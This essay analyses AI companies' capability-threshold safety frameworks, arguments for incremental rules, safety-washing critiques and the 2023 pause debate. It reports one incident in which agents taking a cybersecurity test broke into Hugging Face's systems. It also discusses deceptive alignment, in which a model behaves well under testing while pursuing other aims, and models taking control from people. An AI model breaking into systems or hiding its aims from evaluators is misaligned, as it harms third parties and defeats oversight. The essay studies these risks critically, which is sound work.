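# The case for building AI safety frameworks step by step, and the charge of safety-washing

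## What capability-threshold frameworks are and what is in dispute

A capability-threshold safety framework is a policy in which an AI company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to safeguards for each one. Typical examples of such abilities are guiding a novice through building a biological weapon and running cyberattacks without human involvement. Among the leading developers, Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three began as voluntary documents, though California and the European Union now have legal requirements that overlap with them.

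The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), dates the first formulation to early 2023 and names the researcher Paul Christiano among METR's advisers. METR wrote up the idea in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It credited Christiano with much of the content, and Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with help on framing and language. Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier.

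METR defines an RSP as a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it is prepared to handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. ("Scaling" here covers any gain in capability, including gains from better tools or prompting.) Painter asks developers which abilities they would be unprepared to handle today if they saw them in their own model.

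### The parts of a framework

METR asked for five things in a good policy, and the frameworks that followed keep roughly this shape:

- A threshold, which METR called a "limit": the level of a dangerous capability at which the company requires stronger safeguards.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations, meaning tests of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, with a procedure for running them in time.
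- Safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Others stop users from getting dangerous help out of it. A company needs both, because a thief with the weights can train the model's refusals away.
- A response for the awkward case in which a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR wanted developers to be willing to pause further capability gains.
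- Governance, or "accountability" in METR's list: who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the policy. OpenAI's first framework set up a Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. At Anthropic an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has since April 2026 had the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

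In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitment" for the core of these documents. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs more time to implement them.

Evaluators can seldom test for the tripwire itself, since nobody can run a trial in which novices build and release a real pathogen. They mostly give the model easier tasks instead, such as answering questions about biology. If it does badly on those, it is probably some way from the tripwire. Doing well is weaker evidence that it has reached the tripwire, because a model may pass an easy test and still be of little use to a terrorist. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the "then" part takes effect when tests suggest the tripwire is near, before anyone has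 shown that the model has reached it.

### One commitment, step by step

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, includes a threshold called "Cyber autonomy level 1". A model reaches it when it can fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with weak security. Google DeepMind noted that people with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but it worried that automation would make them much cheaper and let an attacker run them at scale.

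Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was nearing the threshold. It aimed to repeat them each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure combining model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and raw computation; a sixfold rise corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Because a model keeps improving between tests, one that narrowly failed a test set at the threshold level could reach the threshold soon afterwards and go unnoticed until the next round. The company therefore wanted tests easy enough that a model would pass them at least one full interval before it became dangerous.

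If a model passes, the company writes a response plan that draws on two scales of safeguards. The security scale has five levels, from ordinary industry controls to a setup in which people generally have no access to the weights. The deployment scale has four. At level 1, a model with cyberattack skills would be trained to refuse attack requests, filters would be used to detect misuse, and testers would periodically try to break these defenses. At level 2, the company sets a robustness target in advance and releases the model only after testers have shown that the safeguards meet it.

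Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option let the company avoid a pause, provided that no model reached a threshold without suitable security and no model past a threshold was released without suitable deployment safeguards.

The larger gap is in the "then" part of the commitment. The company's 2024 text did not specify which security level or deployment level applies at Cyber autonomy level 1. Karnofsky noticed this, and the company listed the mapping under future work. It had specified the "if" well but offered only a list of possible responses. Its two rivals had gone further at the time. OpenAI allowed itself to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below on risk after safeguards, and to keep developing only those at "high" or below.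 Anthropic tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of increasingly strict safeguards.

OpenAI later took a cyber commitment through most of these steps. Its "Critical" threshold includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. The framework did not cause all of the delay, however. A two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training followed a separate incident, in which agents taking one of the company's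 cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in like that might well have forced a halt even without a threshold.

### Timeline, September 2023 to December 2026

- September 19, 2023: Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect, the first entry in the log that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its revisions.
- September 26, 2023: METR publishes its definition of an RSP.
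- December 18, 2023: OpenAI adopts the beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 17, 2024: Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announce Google DeepMind's first version and call it "exploratory".
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, around an AI summit in Seoul, to publish frameworks by the next summit in France.
- October 15, 2024: Anthropic's version 2.0 takes effect.
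- February 2025: Google DeepMind moves to version 2, by the dates in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).
- March 31, 2025: Anthropic's version 2.1 takes effect.
- April 15, 2025: Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the beta.
- May 14, 2025: Anthropic's version 2.2 takes effect.
- September 22, 2025: Google DeepMind publishes version 3.
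- February 24, 2026: Anthropic releases version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite.
- April 17, 2026: Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower tier of thresholds.
- May 28, 2026: OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which matches its practices to California and EU requirements.
- July 8, 2026: Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes effect. It is still the newest in November in METR's *Published company policies*.
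- August 7, 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.
- August 18, 2026: OpenAI discloses its training pause and, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.
- September 3, 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, in the words of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) its "first model to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity.
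- November 18, 2026: OpenAI describes its safeguards from training through deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### What critics find missing

Capability-threshold frameworks are for working out when a company's next set of safeguards has to be ready. They mostly leave open the separate problem of how to make very highly capable AI safe.

METR acknowledged from the start, in 2023, that adequate protection might take major advances in basic science, on a schedule nobody could predict, for an AI that could cause human extinction or could automate AI research and so quickly bring such an AI about. In that case, it suggested, a company might commit to an indefinite pause. The companies have made similar admissions. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind described the technical means for its highest level of deployment safeguards as an open research problem, and left AI systems that act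 against people's interests to a future version. Anthropic wrote in the policy it put into effect in July 2026 that it could not yet give highly specific detail on which safeguards the higher thresholds would need. A month later, OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

Critics and companies agree that the frameworks are incomplete, but they disagree about how much that matters and what effect publishing one has in the meantime.

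The critics measure frameworks against a full safety plan, which would describe how a developer will keep AI safe all the way to systems far more capable than people. METR's indefinite pause, for example, is a sensible entry in a framework, but a full plan would also have to cover what research could end the pause, what evidence would show that the research had worked, and how people would keep control if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

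No company has met this standard, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Euronews (2025) reported that analysts who studied the institute's winter 2025 index found no company with a testable plan for keeping humans in control. The index described the absence of credible control plans as the sector's "core structural failure", as quoted in The Independent.

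The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades "safety frameworks" and "existential safety" separately, and the two grades are far apart. Anthropic got a B- for its framework and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a C+ and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, largely from public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel is small, and the organization behind it has taken a side. But the same reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, so the D+ is hard to dismiss as general disapproval of the company.

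Some critics doubt that the frameworks do even their narrower job. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought the new version was better structured than the old one. But he objected that it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

METR had already responded to a version of the complaint in October 2023, when it reworded its page because readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. The revised text describes RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, and METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

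Defenders of the incremental approach argue that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety plan, and that a company that waits for one will work under no public rules in the meantime. A rough framework, they say, gets the company to test its models, hire for security and safety, and expose its reasoning to outside criticism, all of which can improve the next version. Legislators can then require the practices that work.

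The safety-washing charge is that a framework lets a company appear to have the danger under control when it has no plan for the systems it is trying to build. On this view, the framework falsely reassures the public, the company's own staff and legislators, which reduces pressure for stronger measures.

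## The argument for starting with imperfect rules

Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, is the fullest incrementalist defense of rough early frameworks.

Karnofsky discloses at the end of the article that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which gives him a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he adds that he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025, a month after the article came out. These ties gave him reasons to like a conclusion under which AI companies keep building while they work out the rules. They don't make the argument wrong, but its premises deserve especially close scrutiny.

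Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. Mature risk management for AI could take decades.
2. Until then, the realistic alternative to rough commitments is no commitments.
3. Using a rough framework reveals flaws that study alone would miss.
4. Companies will revise their frameworks toward strength.
5. Tests, standards and law will grow out of what companies practice.
6. There is time for several rounds of revision before the worst dangers arrive.

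Premises 1 to 3 are enough to conclude that a company should publish something now. Concluding that publishing will achieve anything requires premises 4 to 6, and Karnofsky is more careful about those. He never claims that there is enough time. In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be developed well enough to contain them.

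### Why Karnofsky would not wait for better science

Karnofsky begins with older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses probabilistic risk assessment, which quantifies the risk of possible accidents. For a nuclear plant, it considers only accidents that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. The US Food and Drug Administration generally wants studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Both regulators know which harm they are looking for and have a way to measure it.

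Regulators have much less to work with in AI. A proper assessment of the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, would have to establish which steps of the work a model can make easier, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and by how much. It would also need ways to recognize such a model and to stop people from coaxing the help out of it or stealing its weights. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no such models to study, and no incidents or statistics from which to estimate a frequency. He thought well-grounded answers might not be possible until models that clearly posed the danger already existed. He wrote that a mature field with some consensus could take decades to develop, as it had in other industries.

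Karnofsky's estimate that maturity takes decades is a guess by analogy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that traditional high-risk industries also built up their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. That supports his view of how long maturity takes, but it also means that nuclear engineers learned part of what they know from accidents. AI itself might shorten the process, and by 2026 Karnofsky saw a real chance that it would greatly accelerate safety research. He also saw a real chance that understanding would stay deeply limited.

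Karnofsky's alternative to waiting is based on the software industry's minimum viable product, a first version with just enough in it to be usable. The company releases it, sees what goes wrong and fixes that in the next release. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments should work the same way. A company would try a rule, notice problems, and improve it as research and experience come in. He observes that AI companies release products without waiting for a rigorous analysis of how their models work or how much money they will bring in.

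Six days earlier, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he had argued that companies that scale up their systems without waiting for consensus should not wait for it before committing to safeguards either. I think this is the best part of the case, because the companies' own haste undercuts any excuse for delay. He also described the companies as, in a sense, "building the airplane while flying it". He meant this kindly, but people exposed to the risks might not take it that way.

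If frameworks are early releases, complaints about their lack of rigor are partly irrelevant. Karnofsky suggests critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the key open questions and eventually resolve them. He was not very impressed in December 2024, when he counted few public revisions and many companies had published nothing. Revisions have become more frequent since then, and Anthropic alone went from version 2.0 to version 3.4 in the next nineteen months.

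However, counting revisions doesn't show whether they strengthened or weakened a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no log of its changes and reasons. Karnofsky's advice to track open questions is more useful, because a list of them gives readers something to check in the next version. By February 2026, he was instead asking people to judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption for or against change.

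### Muddling through

The case against waiting for a complete analysis predates AI safety frameworks. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to protecting small savings. He would then list every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and markets, and work out which one served those values best. Nobody has the time or the brainpower for that. Lindblom's alternative is to take a fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, weigh it against a few others and ignore most of the rest. The official then compares a manageable number of options, tries one and adjusts it based on experience.

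Karnofsky's argument is similar, but his companies are in a worse position than Lindblom's official. The official can observe the economy and learn from earlier policies, whereas a framework mostly concerns models that do not exist yet. Lindblom also relied on rivalry, and Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, counts "partisan mutual adjustment", the give-and-take between competing interests, among the theory's basic assumptions. Agencies with different priorities challenge one another and so catch what each has left out. A company can invite comments on its framework, but it revises the document itself, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say.

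Later scholars have accepted Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning more readily than his alternative, muddling through. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that the criticism has held up well because the evidence on the limits of human thinking and on conflicts over values has grown stronger. But muddling through has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy for making decisions, and Bendor calls Lindblom's famous essay "a spent intellectual force". Its components are still used in computer science and operations research, where researchers routinely search close to their current position, adapt in rounds and combine the efforts of many minds. They often also optimize, meaning they pick the option that scores best on a stated measure, although optimization is part of the approach Lindblom rejected.

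This supports one part of the incrementalist defense, Karnofsky's claim that waiting for a full analysis is a mistake. It gives much less support to the hope that a series of small steps will lead somewhere good when nobody has said what "better" means.

### How to tell a first step from a delay

A company that wants to put off hard rules can call its framework early and promise to refine it, just as a company working toward those rules would. Deliberate incrementalism differs in having a stated goal and a test of progress, preferably with dates. In adaptive management, which builds on Lindblom's ideas, environmental managers similarly state their goals, treat each policy as an experiment and measure the results.

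Karnofsky's own program does fairly well here. In the September 2024 primer, he sketched a timetable. For the first year or two, more institutions would publish commitments while companies found out what was practical. After that, formal industry standards and outside audits would get more emphasis. Legislators might have practices mature enough to build on "as soon as two or so years from now". The end goal was regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves. He hedged the dates heavily, but readers can still check them against what happened.

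Most company frameworks give readers less information about what they are working toward. One obvious goal would be a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining one, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable criteria. Without a risk tolerance, it is hard to tell whether version 3 of a framework is closer to adequate than version 2.

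Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. This is an awkward gap, because the main defense of these policies is that they will improve as developers learn more. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes judging frameworks partly on whether they offer ways to improve our understanding of the risks and allow for threats that developers have not yet understood.

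Anthropic has taken steps toward a test of progress. Since February 2026, its policy has required a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are nonbinding, and Anthropic itself will grade its progress toward them, which it says it will do openly.

### Harms that no revision can repair

Software companies can release early because they can usually fix a bug after someone runs into it. But suppose the first version of an AI company's safety framework sets its threshold for biological weapons too high. The company follows its own rules and releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a novice makes one. The company can then lower the threshold and withdraw the model, but that won't stop the outbreak. Similarly, if someone steals a model's weights, the company cannot update the stolen copy.

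Frameworks mostly address harms that are hard to manage by releasing a model and fixing problems as they appear, and Karnofsky chose his tripwires accordingly. In the tripwire paper, he looks for capabilities with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The potential damage also has to stay high after people have seen what the models can do and taken countermeasures. This criterion can exclude fraud, for example, because early incidents might lead banks to improve their defenses before the losses grew too large. So he has already set aside many of the dangers that release-and-fix handles best. Stelling and colleagues likewise argue that irreversible or global harms from AI would eliminate the feedback that let other industries improve gradually.

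A defender can answer that companies are revising a policy, and that many of a policy's faults are found before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's experience supports this to some extent. Karnofsky recalls that when the company set out to meet its ASL-3 security standard, some people believed the aim was to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing model weights, while others thought such insiders were out of scope. That confusion emerged without any theft. Anthropic also found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous in use than it had expected.

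But these are faults that get in people's way. A rule that is too strict or too confusing causes arguments, delays and customer complaints, so a company will hear about it quickly. A rule that is too lax may cause no trouble until something terrible happens. Learning from use will therefore probably turn up more reasons to loosen a framework than to tighten it, even if everyone at the company is acting in good faith. Companies can partly correct for this by paying people to attack their safeguards and by studying near misses, but they have to go looking for that evidence.

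A framework also differs from software in that people may rely on it as a promise. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky wrote in the post that he had always thought of the original as a "v1" and had not expected it to become so difficult to revise. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A company will have trouble describing a document as a draft while also asking people to count on it.

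The objection from irreversible harm also has a limit, because a company with no framework might well have released the same dangerous model, possibly after fewer tests. A weak first framework makes things worse only if it replaced something better or reassured people who would otherwise have acted.

### Whether the alternative was nothing

Many AI companies had no safety framework until 2025, not even a rough one they could improve. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, and more than half of those frameworks dated from that year.

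Even so, a company without good science can borrow what other industries have learned about who should make decisions and who should check them, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposed. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI turned that proposal into 65 criteria and scored twelve companies against them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

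The gap between the typical company and this composite of best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the composite 75%. Much of what was missing needs no new science. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a formal management committee for AI risk, and it had also committed to yearly external audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company can fix any of these gaps without knowing how likely its next model is to help a terrorist. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* suggests assigning an owner to each area of risk and having the owners meet regularly as a committee.

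These scores warrant some caution. Siméon Campos contributed to both the benchmark and the assessment. The assessors also gave credit for written commitments that companies may not keep, and they finished before the 2026 revisions. Some of their results also support Karnofsky's argument. In risk analysis and evaluation, even a composite of every company's best practices scored only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the field may still be developing the methods it needs in this area.

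So Karnofsky's premise is roughly right about measurement but wrong about institutions. In 2024 no company could have borrowed a proven test for whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, but it could have borrowed an internal audit department. Karnofsky doesn't object to such borrowing, and his article suggests laws that would require features like third-party audits while leaving the details to companies. But his advice that critics should spend less effort on missing rigor doesn't follow, because some of that rigor was already available.

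### What would count against each premise

1. The claim that maturity could take decades would look wrong if independent specialists came to agree, within a few years, on a figure for something like the added chance of a biological attack. That had not happened by February 2026, when Anthropic reported that even an extensive laboratory trial had left the size of the biological risk ambiguous.
2. A company that began with established governance practices and still kept pace with its competitors would count against the claim that the alternative is nothing. So would a law with specific, binding safeguards that legislators had written without company drafts to copy from.
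3. Use teaches little if the flaws that companies fix are ones that outsiders had already spotted on a first reading. Google DeepMind's failure to match safeguards to thresholds in 2024 was a flaw of that sort, since anyone could see it on the page. The confusion over insiders at Anthropic seems to have needed an attempt at implementation to bring it out.
4. The most damaging evidence against the hope that companies revise toward strength would be a company dropping a requirement just before a model triggered it, with no new reason to think the requirement mistaken. One case might have an innocent explanation, but the same thing at several companies would be much harder to excuse.
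5. The path from practice to law would look blocked if laws went on requiring companies to publish a framework without ever requiring particular safeguards. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that regulation had not come close to mandating specific ambitious safeguards or pauses. On the testing side, the premise would be in trouble if evaluations kept leaving companies in a grey zone, unable to show that a model's risk is low or that it is high.
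6. There is too little time if models reach a threshold before anyone has worked out the safeguards for it, or if dangerous capabilities arrive faster than companies can rewrite their rules. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company released it a year later.

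## The 2023 debate over whether these policies were a workable pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies kept going. When Anthropic and METR published their first texts on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) that September, people who feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about how these policies related to the pause many of them wanted. Some thought a good RSP was a pause with the details specified, while others thought companies would use RSPs to avoid pausing.

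Evan Hubinger argued that the policies were a workable pause in *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted on October 14, 2023. He disclosed at the top of the post that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

### Hubinger's argument

1. Anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it.
2. A framework contains such a condition. The company stops scaling when its models reach a threshold, and resumes when it meets its targets for safety and security.
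3. Pause advocates should therefore press companies to adopt frameworks with the right conditions.
4. Once companies have frameworks, governments can use them as the basis for binding law, ideally on stricter terms.
5. Before a company scales past the point where a model might be able to take control from people, the law should make it pass a test showing that it understands the model well enough to rule out hidden dangers.

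Hubinger thought that even people who wanted a permanent stop should take this route and ask for thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

Much of his case was political. He argued that companies and governments could act on a request to enact an RSP but did not know what to do with a call for an undefined pause. The strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also argued that early successes would win safety advocates more influence. If 80% of companies had adopted safety standards and the rest were moving ahead without them, governments would have an obvious remedy.

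Several pause advocates rejected the first step. Commenting under Hubinger's post, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote that the open letter did require companies to show outside organizations that scaling is safe before resuming. He objected to presuming that a pause would be temporary. He also doubted that a company could be trusted to judge when to end its own pause, since the competition that drives it to scale would push it to restart. Greg Colbourn wrote that companies should stop building bigger AIs and that people could work out later whether and how to restart.

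Aguirre set a real condition for ending the pause, even though nobody in 2023 could have turned it into a test. So Hubinger was right that a pause needs an ending, but that alone doesn't favor frameworks. The two proposals differ most over models that nobody knows how to classify. A company would not build such a model under Aguirre's pause, but under most frameworks it could keep scaling until its tests suggested that the model was near a threshold.

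### A test that nobody knew how to build

Hubinger's argument relies on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. A safety evaluation, as he called it, measures whether the model would try. He thought evaluators could already do the first reliably, with careful engineering and some extra training of the model, but nobody knew how to do the second.

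A model might behave well in tests while pursuing other aims, a possibility known as deceptive alignment, and watching its behavior might never expose this. Hubinger therefore hoped for tests that would require a company to show that it understood what was going on inside the model. He expected these tests to depend on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what computations a trained network performs.

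Until someone invented a test of model understanding, Hubinger wanted frameworks to leave an explicit gap for it. Companies that reached the danger point without the test would have to stop, which would give them a reason to move people and money from scaling to interpretability. One commenter wanted companies to define the requirement immediately, because if they waited, they would be tempted to choose whatever standard they could meet. Hubinger replied that any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game.

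Hubinger described all this as one way things could go well, without claiming it was likely. He wrote that his sketch would fail if nobody ever solved the problem, but he thought it unfair to hold that against him, because every hopeful story about AI assumed a solution to some unsolved problem. That is a reasonable defense of telling the story. But in a pause advocate's story, companies can at least be kept waiting while the problem is unsolved, whereas Hubinger's works only if governments make the gap binding before companies reach it.

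The researcher David Krueger disputed Hubinger's view that testing models' capabilities was a solved problem. Krueger wrote that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, and that a model connected to other software may be able to do much more than it can alone. Hubinger conceded that his claim was probably too strong. He suggested that companies test whether models can correct their own errors, and restrict release once they can. Restricting release would make testing easier by limiting who could build on the model, but companies might not accept the commercial cost.

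### Two defenders who did not think companies could do it alone

Karnofsky and Christiano, who had both helped METR develop the idea, published their own positions later that October. Neither thought voluntary frameworks were enough.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. His ideal pause would be backed by global regulation and cover better algorithms and the production of advanced chips as well as larger models. He thought it might need to last decades, perhaps with small steps forward along the way.

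He was much less sure about the partial pauses that advocates might get. He thought a US law against larger training runs, with broad public support, would probably be good even without international enforcement at first. He thought an executive order that the next president was likely to overturn would be bad, because developers might resume with better algorithms and more hardware and advance very fast.

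Karnofsky liked RSPs because people who disagreed about the danger could all support them. Someone who thinks catastrophic AI is far off can still agree that a company should stop if its model can help build a bioweapon. He hoped this would create wide agreement that some conditions justify a pause, and make regulation easier to achieve. He wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

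Christiano had more confidence in the policies themselves. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that very good RSPs, implemented effectively, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. He expected strong signs of dangerous capability to appear before a catastrophe, giving companies a chance to add protection or stop. He thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger.

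He agreed that a durable global pause covering hardware would reduce the risk further, but he thought it would be costly and hard to achieve, and he did not want it to be the only option. He thought voluntary policies would probably never cover every developer or have adequate oversight, so he wanted the public to demand more than companies would offer. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he came to think they made effective regulation harder.

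Christiano acknowledged that cutting a large risk tenfold could still leave a large risk. He thought it reasonable to complain about the policies' name, on the grounds that a private company causing a 1% chance of human extinction was not being "responsible". He praised Anthropic for specifying test results that would trigger ASL-3, and for promising to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3. But Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy, and he wanted effective independent oversight.

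### Campos and the standards of other industries

Siméon Campos published a long critique of RSPs shortly before the UK's AI summit in November 2023. He had been studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and thought RSPs lacked the basics. He later helped develop the risk management criteria that SaferAI used to score twelve companies.

Campos's first complaint was that the policies stated no level of acceptable risk. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to be able to survive and spread on its own. He wanted to know whether "unlikely" meant one in ten or one in a thousand. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had bad luck. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, requires reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below once in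 10,000 years.

Campos also found no systematic search for risks. A framework focuses on the dangers its writers have thought of, while accidents such as Fukushima involved combinations of failures that people had not expected. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their answers ranged from above 1% to 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances can't establish such a number, and he did not rely on it alone. He proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and risk specialists to make the estimate publicly.

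Third, Campos criticized what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a company might continue scaling despite unacceptable risk if other developers were more dangerous and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The company would have to admit openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos replied that every company considers itself one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all cite the need to do safety research at the frontier, and Meta and Mistral the need to prevent a concentration of power. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version. Its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

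Finally, he thought the name oversold the policies because it implied that companies would keep scaling and could do it responsibly. He preferred "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a warning that governments should not adopt them as public policy. One participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* made the milder suggestion that METR could have called them "scaling policies" and then advised companies on which ones would be responsible.

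A defender replied that Campos had spent nearly all his effort proving that current RSPs were insufficient, which supporters already accepted. The defender thought the real disagreement was over whether adopting RSPs would make better regulation easier to pass later. That is partly fair, but Campos had also addressed the hope of later improvement. When people told him that version 1 was only a start, he asked for an example of any industry that had raised its ambitions enough within five years; aviation had done it over decades, after many crashes.

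### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, an advocacy group launched by people from the AI company Conjecture, campaigned against RSPs before the same summit. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, argued that the policies' main purpose was to give politicians something to point to when they went home and claimed to have acted. He described the underlying policy as "nothing". He said AI companies were trying to use the summit to lock in an unregulated race.

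Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, gave the campaign's position in more detail. They made five objections:

- RSPs reverse the burden of proof, because a company may continue until someone shows that its model is dangerous.
- Nobody outside the company can enforce them.
- The safeguards for very capable systems do not exist.
- Companies do not have to specify what they will do when they find a dangerous capability.
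- The tests cannot cover every dangerous capability or every situation in which it might matter.

Their alternative would have stopped much of the frontier work then under way. They wanted an international ban on training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit they described as about the size of ChatGPT. One multinational institution would be exempt and do the most advanced research in secure facilities. Below the cap, developers of large models would have to show regulators that their systems were safe before building them.

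Miotti and Wasil were right about enforcement, and the companies admitted that the safeguards were missing. But Miotti and Wasil's claim about concrete commitments went too far, since METR's definition called for companies to state the conditions under which they would stop, and Anthropic had tied ASL-3 to particular tests. They also oversimplified the burden of proof. They were right that below a threshold, a company could continue until tests showed a problem. But for ASL-4, Anthropic's preliminary guidance called for an affirmative case that the model was safe, which is close to what ControlAI wanted from everyone.

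Their own proposal would have dealt with models that nobody could classify, but it needed the major governments to agree on a cap and enforce it, and they gave no sign of doing so. Some commenters on the RSP posts argued that such judgments about feasibility were partly self-fulfilling, because a moratorium became less realistic every time Anthropic or METR called it unrealistic.

### Ideal policies and actual ones

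In one of the most pointed replies to Hubinger's post, a commenter accused RSP defenders of a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of promoting an ambitious claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The commenter feared that officials would hear about an ideal RSP and come away with too good an impression of the real ones.

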